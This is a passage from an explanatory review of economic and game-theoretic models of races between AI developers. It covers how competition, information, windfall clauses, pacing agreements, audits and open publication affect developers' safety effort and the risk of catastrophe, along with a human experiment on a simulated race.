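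With five teams, the risk is 80 percent. Each team wins only a fifth of the time, so it has less reason to care how dangerous its own project is. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is 60 percent with five teams and zero with two.

In this model, teams can end up in a dangerous race even though a disaster would hit all of them and they know exactly how likely it is. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each would have a 50 percent chance of success if both took full precautions, compared with 25 percent when they race. They still cut safety because either team could gain by cutting a little more than the other.

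### What developers know about one another

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has little to lose by cutting safety, because it would rarely win by being careful. Stronger teams guard against this by cutting safety too, though by less. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. The strongest possible team chooses 0.5, which is what every team chooses when nobody knows anything, and all weaker teams choose less. To find the overall risk, we average over the winner's possible capabilities. Writing *k* for *en* − *e* + 1, the result is:

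**risk = 1 − nμ / ((n + 1)k)** if *μ* is less than *k*

**risk = kⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ)** otherwise

If every team knows every capability, the race comes down to the two strongest. Suppose the leader's capability is *Δ* higher than the runner-up's. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *Δ* below the leader's. The leader cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the danger, which happens at *Δ*/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, because the runner-up would then have to abandon all precautions just to draw level. Averaging over the possible leads gives:

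**risk = 1 − μ / (e(n + 1))** if *μ* is less than *e*

**risk = 1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ)** otherwise

The table gives the risk of disaster in each case when *μ* = 1.

| Enmity | Teams | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

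Information always raises the risk here because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to gamble on less safety effort. Without any information, it would choose one level of effort to suit its average position.

Whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous depends on the other parameters. At an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. With two teams and an enmity of 1, raising *μ* to 3 makes public information the more dangerous. The risk is then zero with no information, 15 percent when teams know only their own capability, and 30 percent when everything is public. When capabilities are private, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weaker still. When capabilities are public, the winner takes big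 risks if the top two teams are close in capability.

The leader in this model is certain to win, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) relaxes this assumption in a two-player race, so that a small lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Rivals then compete less if they learn they are far apart, and put less effort into safety if they learn they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is nearly decisive. A rule requiring developers to disclose their progress could therefore reduce competition in a race with a clear leader but make a close race more dangerous.

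### Why developers join a race they expect to lose from

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

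In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole puts more of those resources into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a certain number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they race anyway. That number depends on the circumstances, so there is no universal limit such as three or five.

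A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose winning is worth 120 to a firm and a catastrophe costs every firm 100, whether or not it joined the race. With two firms racing, the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent. Each firm has a 35 percent chance of winning without a catastrophe, which is worth 42 on average, and a 30 percent chance of losing 100, so its expected gain is 12.

A third firm now considers entering, which would raise the risk to 40 percent. Each firm would then have a 20 percent chance of winning safely, worth 24, and an expected loss from catastrophe of 40, for a total of −16. If the third firm stays out, it still faces the 30 percent risk created by the other two, with no chance of the prize, and expects −30, so it enters. The other two could withdraw, but they face the same choice between −16 and −30, so they stay, even though all three would be better off if nobody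 built AGI.

Dziuda gives a similar explanation in an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would harm the firms whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why some company leaders warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology that might cause it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may support regulation for selfish reasons, because a common rule would relieve the pressure to match their rivals.

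*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that firms can make now or later. It finds a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money after accounting for the risk. This region widens as the possible catastrophe gets larger. Waiting offers a firm little protection because it would still suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival, and it would have no chance of controlling the technology.

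In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. They make AGI safer when there are few firms, since each can spend more on safety as well as speed, but more dangerous above the critical number of firms. Limiting access to chips could therefore make AGI less safe when there are only a few developers, and subsidising computing power could do the same when there are many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

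The model also allows for a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. In some circumstances this helps, partly because private firms respond by becoming more cautious.

### The most reckless rival

Developers differ in how much they care about catastrophe, but Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives a reason to doubt that the careful ones raise average safety effort. In his model, each rival decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the rival's chance of winning, but a catastrophe destroys everyone if the least restricted technology crosses an unknown threshold.

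The danger depends only on the least restricted technology, so a rival that restricts its own more tightly lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. It does better by loosening its restrictions to match. All the rivals therefore settle on the same level of restriction, however much their preferences differ.

Whether a level of safety effort is stable depends entirely on the developer whose desire to win is strongest relative to its fear of catastrophe. If that developer would gain by cutting safety effort further, it does, and the others follow. A developer sincerely committed to safety can influence the outcome only if it is itself the most reckless company or can change that company's behaviour.

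Suppose the prize is worth only a tenth as much to the most reckless rival as avoiding the catastrophe, and that danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen. With two rivals, the risk depends on how much of an advantage looser restrictions bring:

- If technology that is 10 percent less restricted has odds of about 4 to 3 of beating its rival, the risk of catastrophe is about 7 percent.
- If it has odds of about 17 to 1, the risk is about 42 percent.

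Both figures describe the safest level that the rivals can sustain, which Polborn expects them to coordinate on. But complete recklessness is also always stable, because a rival gains nothing by being careful once another has removed every restriction.

### Whether more developers make a race more dangerous

Adding competitors increases risk in the 2026 model that Polborn wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, but his 2025 model gives a different result. In that model, two rivals are the worst case as long as no rival values the prize more than avoiding catastrophe, and each further rival makes the outcome safer or leaves it unchanged.

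In the example above, five rivals would lower the 7 percent risk to about 5 percent and the 42 percent risk to about 38 percent. Polborn's formula gives 32 percent instead of 38 because it checks only whether a rival would gain by loosening its restrictions very slightly. At 32 percent, a rival could gain by loosening them by 5 percent. The lowest risk at which no rival would want to loosen its restrictions by any amount is about 38 percent.

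The disagreement comes from what a developer gains and loses by reducing safety. In the no-information race of Armstrong and colleagues, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cut is dangerous only if that team wins, which happens less often in a larger field, so adding teams lowers the risk a team takes by cutting safety. In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer can trigger the catastrophe without winning, so its carelessness stays just as dangerous to it as the field grows. The advantage of being slightly ahead shrinks, because there are more rivals to beat.

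In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that the effect of adding companies also depends on how much danger each one adds. In the main version of his model, extra companies do not change the total danger at a given speed, so each company is responsible for a smaller part of it and has more reason to hurry. Two companies devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50 percent, and four devote 95 percent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two companies to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Gan set the model up so that three companies would face a 75 percent risk, so the direction of the change is more informative than the levels.

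In another version, each new company adds a fixed amount of danger. Individual companies may then slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five companies, because more companies are doing dangerous work.

A government deciding whether to let two AI companies merge could find support in this literature for either decision. The case for allowing the merger is strongest if each company's project is a separate source of danger. It is weaker if a single reckless company can cause a catastrophe, because a merger between its more careful rivals would leave that company operating.

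### Sharing the winner's gains

Developers would compete less fiercely if losing the race hurt them less. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

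Let *τ* be the share of the profits that the winner gives away, and let *d* measure how teams feel about where the money goes. If *d* is 0, they value donated profits as much as their own. If *d* is 1, they consider the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the teams' behaviour exactly as if their enmity had fallen to:

**new enmity = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)**

In the race with two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and public information, the risk is 67 percent. If the winner gives away half its profits and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.56 and the risk to 45 percent. If the winner gives away 90 percent, enmity falls to 0.12 and the risk to 12 percent. If it gives away everything, the teams no longer care which of them wins, so they take full precautions.

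Teams in a dangerous race have little to lose by making such a promise. In the example with two teams, each has a one in six chance of winning with a successful project. If both promised to give away everything, the danger would disappear and each would get 1 − *d* for certain, so both would gain if *d* were below five-sixths. With five teams, the limit would rise to 29/30, because the race is so dangerous that almost any safe outcome is better. In a milder race, with *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, two teams would agree only if *d* were below about 0.4.

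Bova and colleagues also find that teams often have even more reason to sign the clause once they know who is ahead. But a leader so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway has no reason to sign, since it would give up its profits and gain nothing in return.

The practical difficulties are larger than the model suggests. A developer that signs alone gives up profits without making its rivals race any less, so the clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined. One refusal, perhaps by a foreign company, would block it. A company that won the race might also become powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to enforce its promise. And a windfall clause works best when developers are racing for money, because founders who want power or fame cannot easily give those away.

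### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a winner that takes no precautions always causes a disaster. The high risks in the table result largely from this assumption, but relaxing it does not make the teams more careful. Suppose a winner with no precautions causes a disaster only 10 percent of the time. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, a team that cuts its safety level by one percentage point still raises its chance of winning by one point, which adds at least 0.9 points to its chance of success. The extra danger lowers that chance by only 0.05 points, so both teams abandon all precautions and the risk of disaster is 10 percent.

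By the same calculation, the teams take precautions only if an AI built without them would cause a disaster more than two-thirds of the time. So even if catastrophe is unlikely, there is still reason to expect too little safety effort.

The models also assume that one developer takes the prize. If several companies can share the market, or customers can easily switch to a later and better product, a few months' lead is worth less. Gan allows for this by making the winner depend on chance as well as speed, which weakens the race but doesn't end it. In his model, a company that arrives a year before two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

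But if several developers survive the race, the losers' systems still exist and may be unsafe, a danger that a model with a single winner leaves out. Emery and colleagues model overall risk as depending partly on the loser's precautions, and find that risk rises as those precautions matter more. Losers tend to be weaker competitors that take fewer precautions, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's. A market with room for many developers could put less pressure on each of them and still end up with more dangerous systems in use.

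Another assumption in the models is that more safety always reduces speed, at a fixed rate. This does not hold for safety work that also helps sell the product, so the models apply only to other precautions, such as waiting for more tests or leaving out a profitable but dangerous feature. If most effective safety work also helps sales, the race matters less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks, which would also make the race matter less.

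Better safety research can also lead developers to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept the same speed. But because the danger is smaller, the competing companies speed up, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction and leaves the chance at 66 percent.

Teams in most of these models choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that a single, simultaneous choice prevents developers from watching one another and coordinating. A real company can slow down, see whether its rivals do the same, and speed up again if they don't. In models where firms can respond in this way, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mutual restraint is sometimes stable. Single-choice models therefore probably exaggerate the danger when developers can observe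 one another well. They are more reliable for decisions that are hard to see or reverse, such as skipping an internal test or releasing a model's weights.

### How people behave in a simulated race

Real people may not respond to a race as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more in every round, at least 2 units compared with at most 1 for Safe.

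From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

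Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and people who disliked risk to choose Unsafe less often. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 percent as with 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

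The rules may explain the first result. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units, while a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one unsafe choice carries a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the player's expected earnings are about 99 units, compared with 103 when the maximum is 60 percent. The treatment greatly changed the maximum risk but hardly changed the expected reward for an occasional unsafe choice, so the result is only weak evidence that people ignore risk.

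After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that one company's shortcuts put pressure on its competitors to take shortcuts too.

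The evidence for the title's finding about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns are associations, because every choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

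The experiment does not test how people act when a catastrophe would be shared, because a setback cost a player their own earnings and did not harm their opponent. A shared risk might make people less careful, because part of the harm would fall on others, or more careful, if they minded hurting an opponent. Every participant also had a rival, so there was no comparison group playing without competition. At most, the results show that some people respond to risky moves with risky moves of their own.

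In other models, companies copy whatever seems to succeed instead of calculating the best strategy. Bova and colleagues report that in earlier models of this kind by Han and colleagues, companies often ignored safety norms unless policy gave them a reason to follow them. Fernández Domingos and Han modeled their own experiment in a similar way, using four types of player. One type always chose Safe and another always chose Unsafe. The other two copied their opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

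When the simulated players usually imitated whoever was earning more, those who always chose Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 percent, the most successful players began with Unsafe and then copied their opponent, while at 90 percent they began with Safe before copying. This suggests that a large enough private penalty can support cautious behaviour even in a race. But the model matched the human participants best when its players gave little weight to earnings and often tried strategies at random, so it explains only part of what people did.

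Language models are a poor substitute for people in this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the same race with frontier language models and extended it to more than two companies. The models played more extreme and less varied strategies than the human participants.

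## When shared danger is enough to make rivals slow down

Companies that agree to slow down as long as their rivals do might keep to the agreement without a government to enforce it, if every company knew that breaking it would start a race it would rather avoid. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how large the danger must be for profit-seeking firms to keep to such an agreement.

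### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a constant rate *g* that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both face a hazard, a yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A pause does not remove the hazard at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

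At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a yearly rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace, meaning they keep exactly to the threshold, each firm's profit grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but neither firm is in danger.

The simplest case has the same hazard, *λ*, however far the firms are above the threshold. If they start level at the threshold, each firm's expected future profits, as a multiple of this year's profit, are:

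**pacing together = 1 / (r − g(α − β))**

**racing together = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)**

Here *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values money that arrives a year later. Suppose *r* is 10 percent, *α* − *β* is 6 percent and *g* is 0.5. Pacing is then worth 14.3 times this year's profit. Racing would be worth 25 times this year's profit if it were safe, but only 14.3 times at a hazard of 3 percent a year. In general, pacing together is worth more than racing together when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra growth that racing brings.

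If the hazard is below 3 percent a year, no agreement to pace can last. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races gets at least the payoff it would get if both raced, which is more than pacing offers. At a hazard of 2 percent a year, the firms would race and face an 18 percent chance of disaster within ten years. A government that counted lives as well as profits would want them to slow down at a hazard far below 3 percent.

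### The temptation to cheat

If rivals can see each other's capabilities, they can sustain pacing as soon as the hazard is large enough that pacing together beats racing together. Each firm would like to race while its rival paces, but a firm that speeds up gains no lead because its rival speeds up too, and both end up in the race they wanted to avoid. A threat to race forever after any breach is therefore enough to keep both firms pacing. A milder strategy also works, in which a firm that falls behind races until it has caught up and both then return to pacing.

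A single firm's incentives also determine whether racing is stable. Suppose *α* is 10 percent and *β* is 4 percent, and a firm at the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)*α*, or 5 percentage points a year, but it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. If the hazard is above 5 percent, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival never will, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. This applies only to a firm that is ahead, because if the two were level, the rival would cross the threshold anyway and one firm's restraint would not reduce the danger.

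The table shows the three regions for these made-up growth rates. Its last column gives the longest delay in discovering a rival's progress at which pacing still holds.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Stable if capabilities are visible | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing only | None |
| 3.5% | 13.3 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing | 4 years |
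| 4% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing | 9.3 years |
| 6% | 10.0 | 14.3 | Pacing only | Any |

The delay matters because companies use new models internally before they release them. A firm that races in secret builds a lead and keeps it after its rival finds out and joins in, so here the temptation to cheat does limit pacing. The delay that pacing can tolerate may be several years, but it shrinks quickly near the lower cutoff and is about nine months at a hazard of 3.1 percent. When progress is hidden, a race that both firms expect can also sustain itself at any level of hazard.

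Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. They suggest using outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A developer that opens its internal work to an evaluator loses some secrecy but gives its rivals a reason not to race.

### What can still go wrong

Between the two cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. One firm slowing down first does not solve this. In one example, where the hazard grows as the firms move further above the threshold, the leader slows down but its rival keeps racing until the two are level. The leader then resumes racing, having lost about 1.5 percent of the value it would have had by racing throughout. That small loss is enough to make a purely self-interested firm race from the start.

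The firms may also wait too long, because pacing in this model is much easier to start early than to return to later. At a hazard of 4 percent, two evenly matched firms that have already passed the threshold will pause for at most about two years while safety catches up. If safety is further behind than that, they race forever, because they would lose growth during a long pause while their existing systems still endangered them.

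Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, pacing would become stable at a hazard of 1.2 percent, and perpetual racing would stop being stable above 2 percent. Patience helps only if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

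Cooperation between the firms can still endanger everyone else. When a firm's own progress raises its profit fast enough to outweigh discounting and the hazard, the two can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each tolerates the danger during its rival's turn because its own turn comes later. So a regulator who sees two developers coordinating cannot assume they have agreed on the safe speed.

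The model's most optimistic assumption is probably that both firms know where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and a developer that believes it is still below the threshold will see no reason to slow down. The model also has only two firms, so each always knows who broke the agreement.

### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

The "suicide region" model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* leads to the opposite conclusion. Its two rivals, which the paper calls sovereign agents, each decide when to deploy AGI. The payoffs to deploying first and to coming second are:

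**first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**second = SπV − (1 − π)D**

Suppose the value of AGI (*V*) is 100, the chance that it is safe (*π*) is 0.8, the loss that a disaster causes each rival (*D*) is 500, the cost of deployment (*I*) is 10, and the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second (*S*) is 0. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −30, and coming second −100. If the disaster were ten times worse, the payoffs would be −930 and −1,000. Deploying first is better by 70 in either case, because the expected loss from disaster is the same for whoever deploys first and whoever comes second.

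A rival therefore deploys if AGI is worth more than 12.5, although it can expect to profit only if AGI is worth more than 137.5. The suicide region lies between these two values. When *D* is 5,000, the region runs from 12.5 to about 1,260.

If neither rival deployed, both would get zero, which is better than −30. The model leaves out this possibility because it covers a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a first strike becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive. The paper also notes that in a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts before the race, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

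The two models differ mainly in what happens when one side holds back. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down together and speed up again if the agreement fails. In the suicide-region model, the rival deploys anyway, which ends the game. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also both keep earning, whereas the loser in the suicide-region model gets almost nothing. If the loser received half the value, neither side would gain by going first and the suicide region would disappear.

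The results also overlap between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, where racing is stable because each firm expects the other to race, even though both would be better off pacing. The suicide-region model assumes that expectation. It fits best in the last weeks before a deployment that both sides think will be decisive, and less well while several developers are selling competing models and can still respond to one another.

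In the suicide-region model too, monitoring calms a race that has a clear leader. But near the finish, monitoring could lead a developer that is behind to rush out an unsafe system because it knows it is about to lose.

The models also differ on what a serious accident would change. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that convinced both firms that the hazard was 4 percent rather than 2 percent would make pacing possible. In the suicide-region model, it would change nothing unless governments responded by altering the payoffs, for example by making the deployer alone bear the losses from a disaster.

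The cancellation also depends on both rivals being equally safe. If a developer believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, going first has an extra benefit of 0.1 × *D*. This benefit rises from 50 to 500 as *D* rises from 500 to 5,000, so the developers most afraid of a disaster may hurry the most. The paper calls this the saviour's trap. A developer that thought its rival was safer would hold back if *D* were large enough, but few companies seem likely to believe that about a competitor.

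### Whether racing serves the racer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for an actor that cares only about itself. They write mainly about states and grant much of what supporters of a race believe, including that AGI may be possible soon. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and then revise two of its payoffs. The numbers are one side's payoffs, and only their order matters.

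| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

The paper lowers the payoff when both rivals race because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. It lists loss of control of a misaligned system, misuse by whoever controls AGI, a preventive war by a country that fears losing, a breakdown of institutions under repeated shocks, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical alignment research would directly address only the first. A race also weakens that research. A test that reveals a dangerous ability is of little use if nobody is willing to stop, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems.

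A developer has less to gain from racing alone because winning may not let it dominate the loser. Domination might require a large lead, and a rival could prevent one by stealing the leader's model, training its own system on that model's answers or sabotaging the leader's data centre.

With the revised numbers, racing has the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back, and a payoff 1 higher if the rival races, so it is never the worse choice. The argument for holding back therefore also depends on the claim that an actor's choice affects its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing persuades others that they must race too, while an actor that holds back can still use treaties, inspections and penalties to discourage others from racing.

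If we treat the payoffs as amounts and assume that racing makes the rival certain to race, racing yields 1. Holding back yields more as long as the chance that the rival races anyway is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, which is the situation in the suicide-region model.

The argument that shared danger makes rivals slow down is weaker for companies than for states. A developer can profit from winning without dominating the world, since a lead of a few months might bring in customers and investors. It also can't use treaties or sanctions to discourage a competitor. The risk of catastrophe still gives a company a reason to slow down, but the company would bear only a small part of the total loss.

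### How much slower a common rule would be

Gan estimates how far competition could push developers away from the pace they would choose together. In his main scenario, three developers compete during a takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses a fixed share for capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three have at stake.

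| Scenario | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

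Research continues even at a share of 0.06 percent, because computing power in the model doubles every six months. After 69 months, that share amounts to more than three times the computing power that the racing developers use for research at the start. Meanwhile, safety knowledge accumulates and makes each later step less dangerous.

The common rule is the one that would be best for the developers. It is not the social optimum, because it leaves out what customers would lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

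None of the three racing developers has a reason to delay by a month alone. If one did, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 25 to 25.7 percent, which would increase its expected payoff by about 2.75 percent. But two losses would cancel that gain: 2.5 percent because a rival would be more likely to win, and 0.25 percent because the money would come later. If all three took the extra month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise to about 27 percent, nobody's odds of winning would change, and each would lose only the 0.25 percent from getting the money later.

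### Separating the contest from the uncounted hazard

Two forces make the outcome of the race differ from that of the common rule. The developers are competing for a prize that goes to only one of them, and each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. Gan measures how much each force matters by removing one and then the other, and the results depend heavily on which is removed first.

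Removing the contest, so that speed no longer affects who wins, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. This closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule, and the remaining 9 percent is due to the hazard that developers add but don't count. If each developer is first made to count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

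The order matters because the two forces multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every advantage of speed, including better odds of winning, were three times as large. Removing either force therefore also removes much of the other's effect.

These results come from a scenario whose inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if he removes the contest first and 20 percent if he removes it second, an average of 44 percent. The common rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent, a much smaller absolute improvement than when he starts from 75 percent.

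The contest's large role also results partly from the method. Gan assumed that racing developers give half their computing power to capability research, then set the reward for speed high enough to explain that choice, rather than measuring how much the market rewards a head start. Discounting and the uncounted hazard could explain less than a tenth of the pressure he needed, so he attributed the rest to the contest. If real developers hurry because they underestimate the danger, this method would count the effect of their mistake as competitive pressure.

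The share of the gap that Gan attributes to the contest when he removes it first hardly changes if the assumed research share is 25 or 75 percent, but it does change with the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the uncounted hazard are enough to push developers past the assumed 50 percent even without a contest. Many AI researchers give estimates in that range, although they were not asked about a takeoff at full speed. Gan's main finding that developers would go slower if they chose jointly than they do separately is more reliable than his estimates of how much each cause contributes.

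### One company's restraint

Suppose only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share. Its rivals cut their shares from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

The restrained developer would need 69 months to finish, while its rivals finish after about 20, so by Gan's formula its chance of winning falls from one in three to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff drops by about a fifth, even though the world is safer, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. Under the common rule, each of the three developers would get more than three times what it gets from racing.

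In Gan's model, a promise by all three developers to follow the common rule would not hold without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again. Unlike the developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they cannot see a breach and respond to it. An agreement between competitors to slow down may also raise questions under competition law, so even a self-enforcing agreement could need government permission.

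### Open publication and audits

Publishing everything would slow Gan's developers as much as the common rule does. In an ideal version of open source, every developer releases all its capability findings immediately, so they all share one frontier and none can get ahead. A developer that does more research brings forward the arrival date and raises the hazard for everyone in the same proportion, so it weighs earlier arrival against greater hazard as the whole industry would.

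Real publication would fall well short of this. Delaying publication by a few months restores part of the contest, and so does keeping some research private. Foreign competitors could use the findings without sharing their own. The model also leaves out the danger that criminals or hostile governments would misuse the published research, because the catastrophe it describes is a loss of control.

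In Gan's model, audits that check safety without limiting speed do not slow the race. He applies this to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which lets each company choose its own pace. If audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the racing developers would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. That reduction is slightly larger than one company's restraint achieves, but under a common rule the same safety budget would lower the chance to 4.1 percent.

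The racing developers in Gan's model would have no computing power left for customers, but only because the model ignores what customers pay during the takeoff. A real company that needed the revenue could not speed up as much, so the audits might lower the risk by more than Gan calculates.

His finding also assumes that developers choose their speed once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an auditor that told each developer how fast its rivals were moving could make pacing stable without setting any limit, because no developer could secretly build a lead. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results. Results shared only with a company's own board might improve its safety work, but they would not give a rival the evidence it needs to slow down.

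## Whether customers and reputation reward safety

Customers could make a developer careful even if its rivals never slow down. A business that pays for an AI model wants it to follow instructions, protect confidential information and avoid embarrassing mistakes, so a developer whose model does this better can charge more or sell more. If the work that makes a model reliable also makes it safe, customers already pay for some of the safety work that the race models treat purely as a cost.

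### How sales can pay for safety

Askell and colleagues give the standard economic case. Buyers who prefer safer products and can tell which ones are safer will avoid the dangerous ones or pay less for them. They might learn which are safer before release or from what goes wrong afterwards. A company that sells a dangerous product also damages its reputation, which matters most if it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years.

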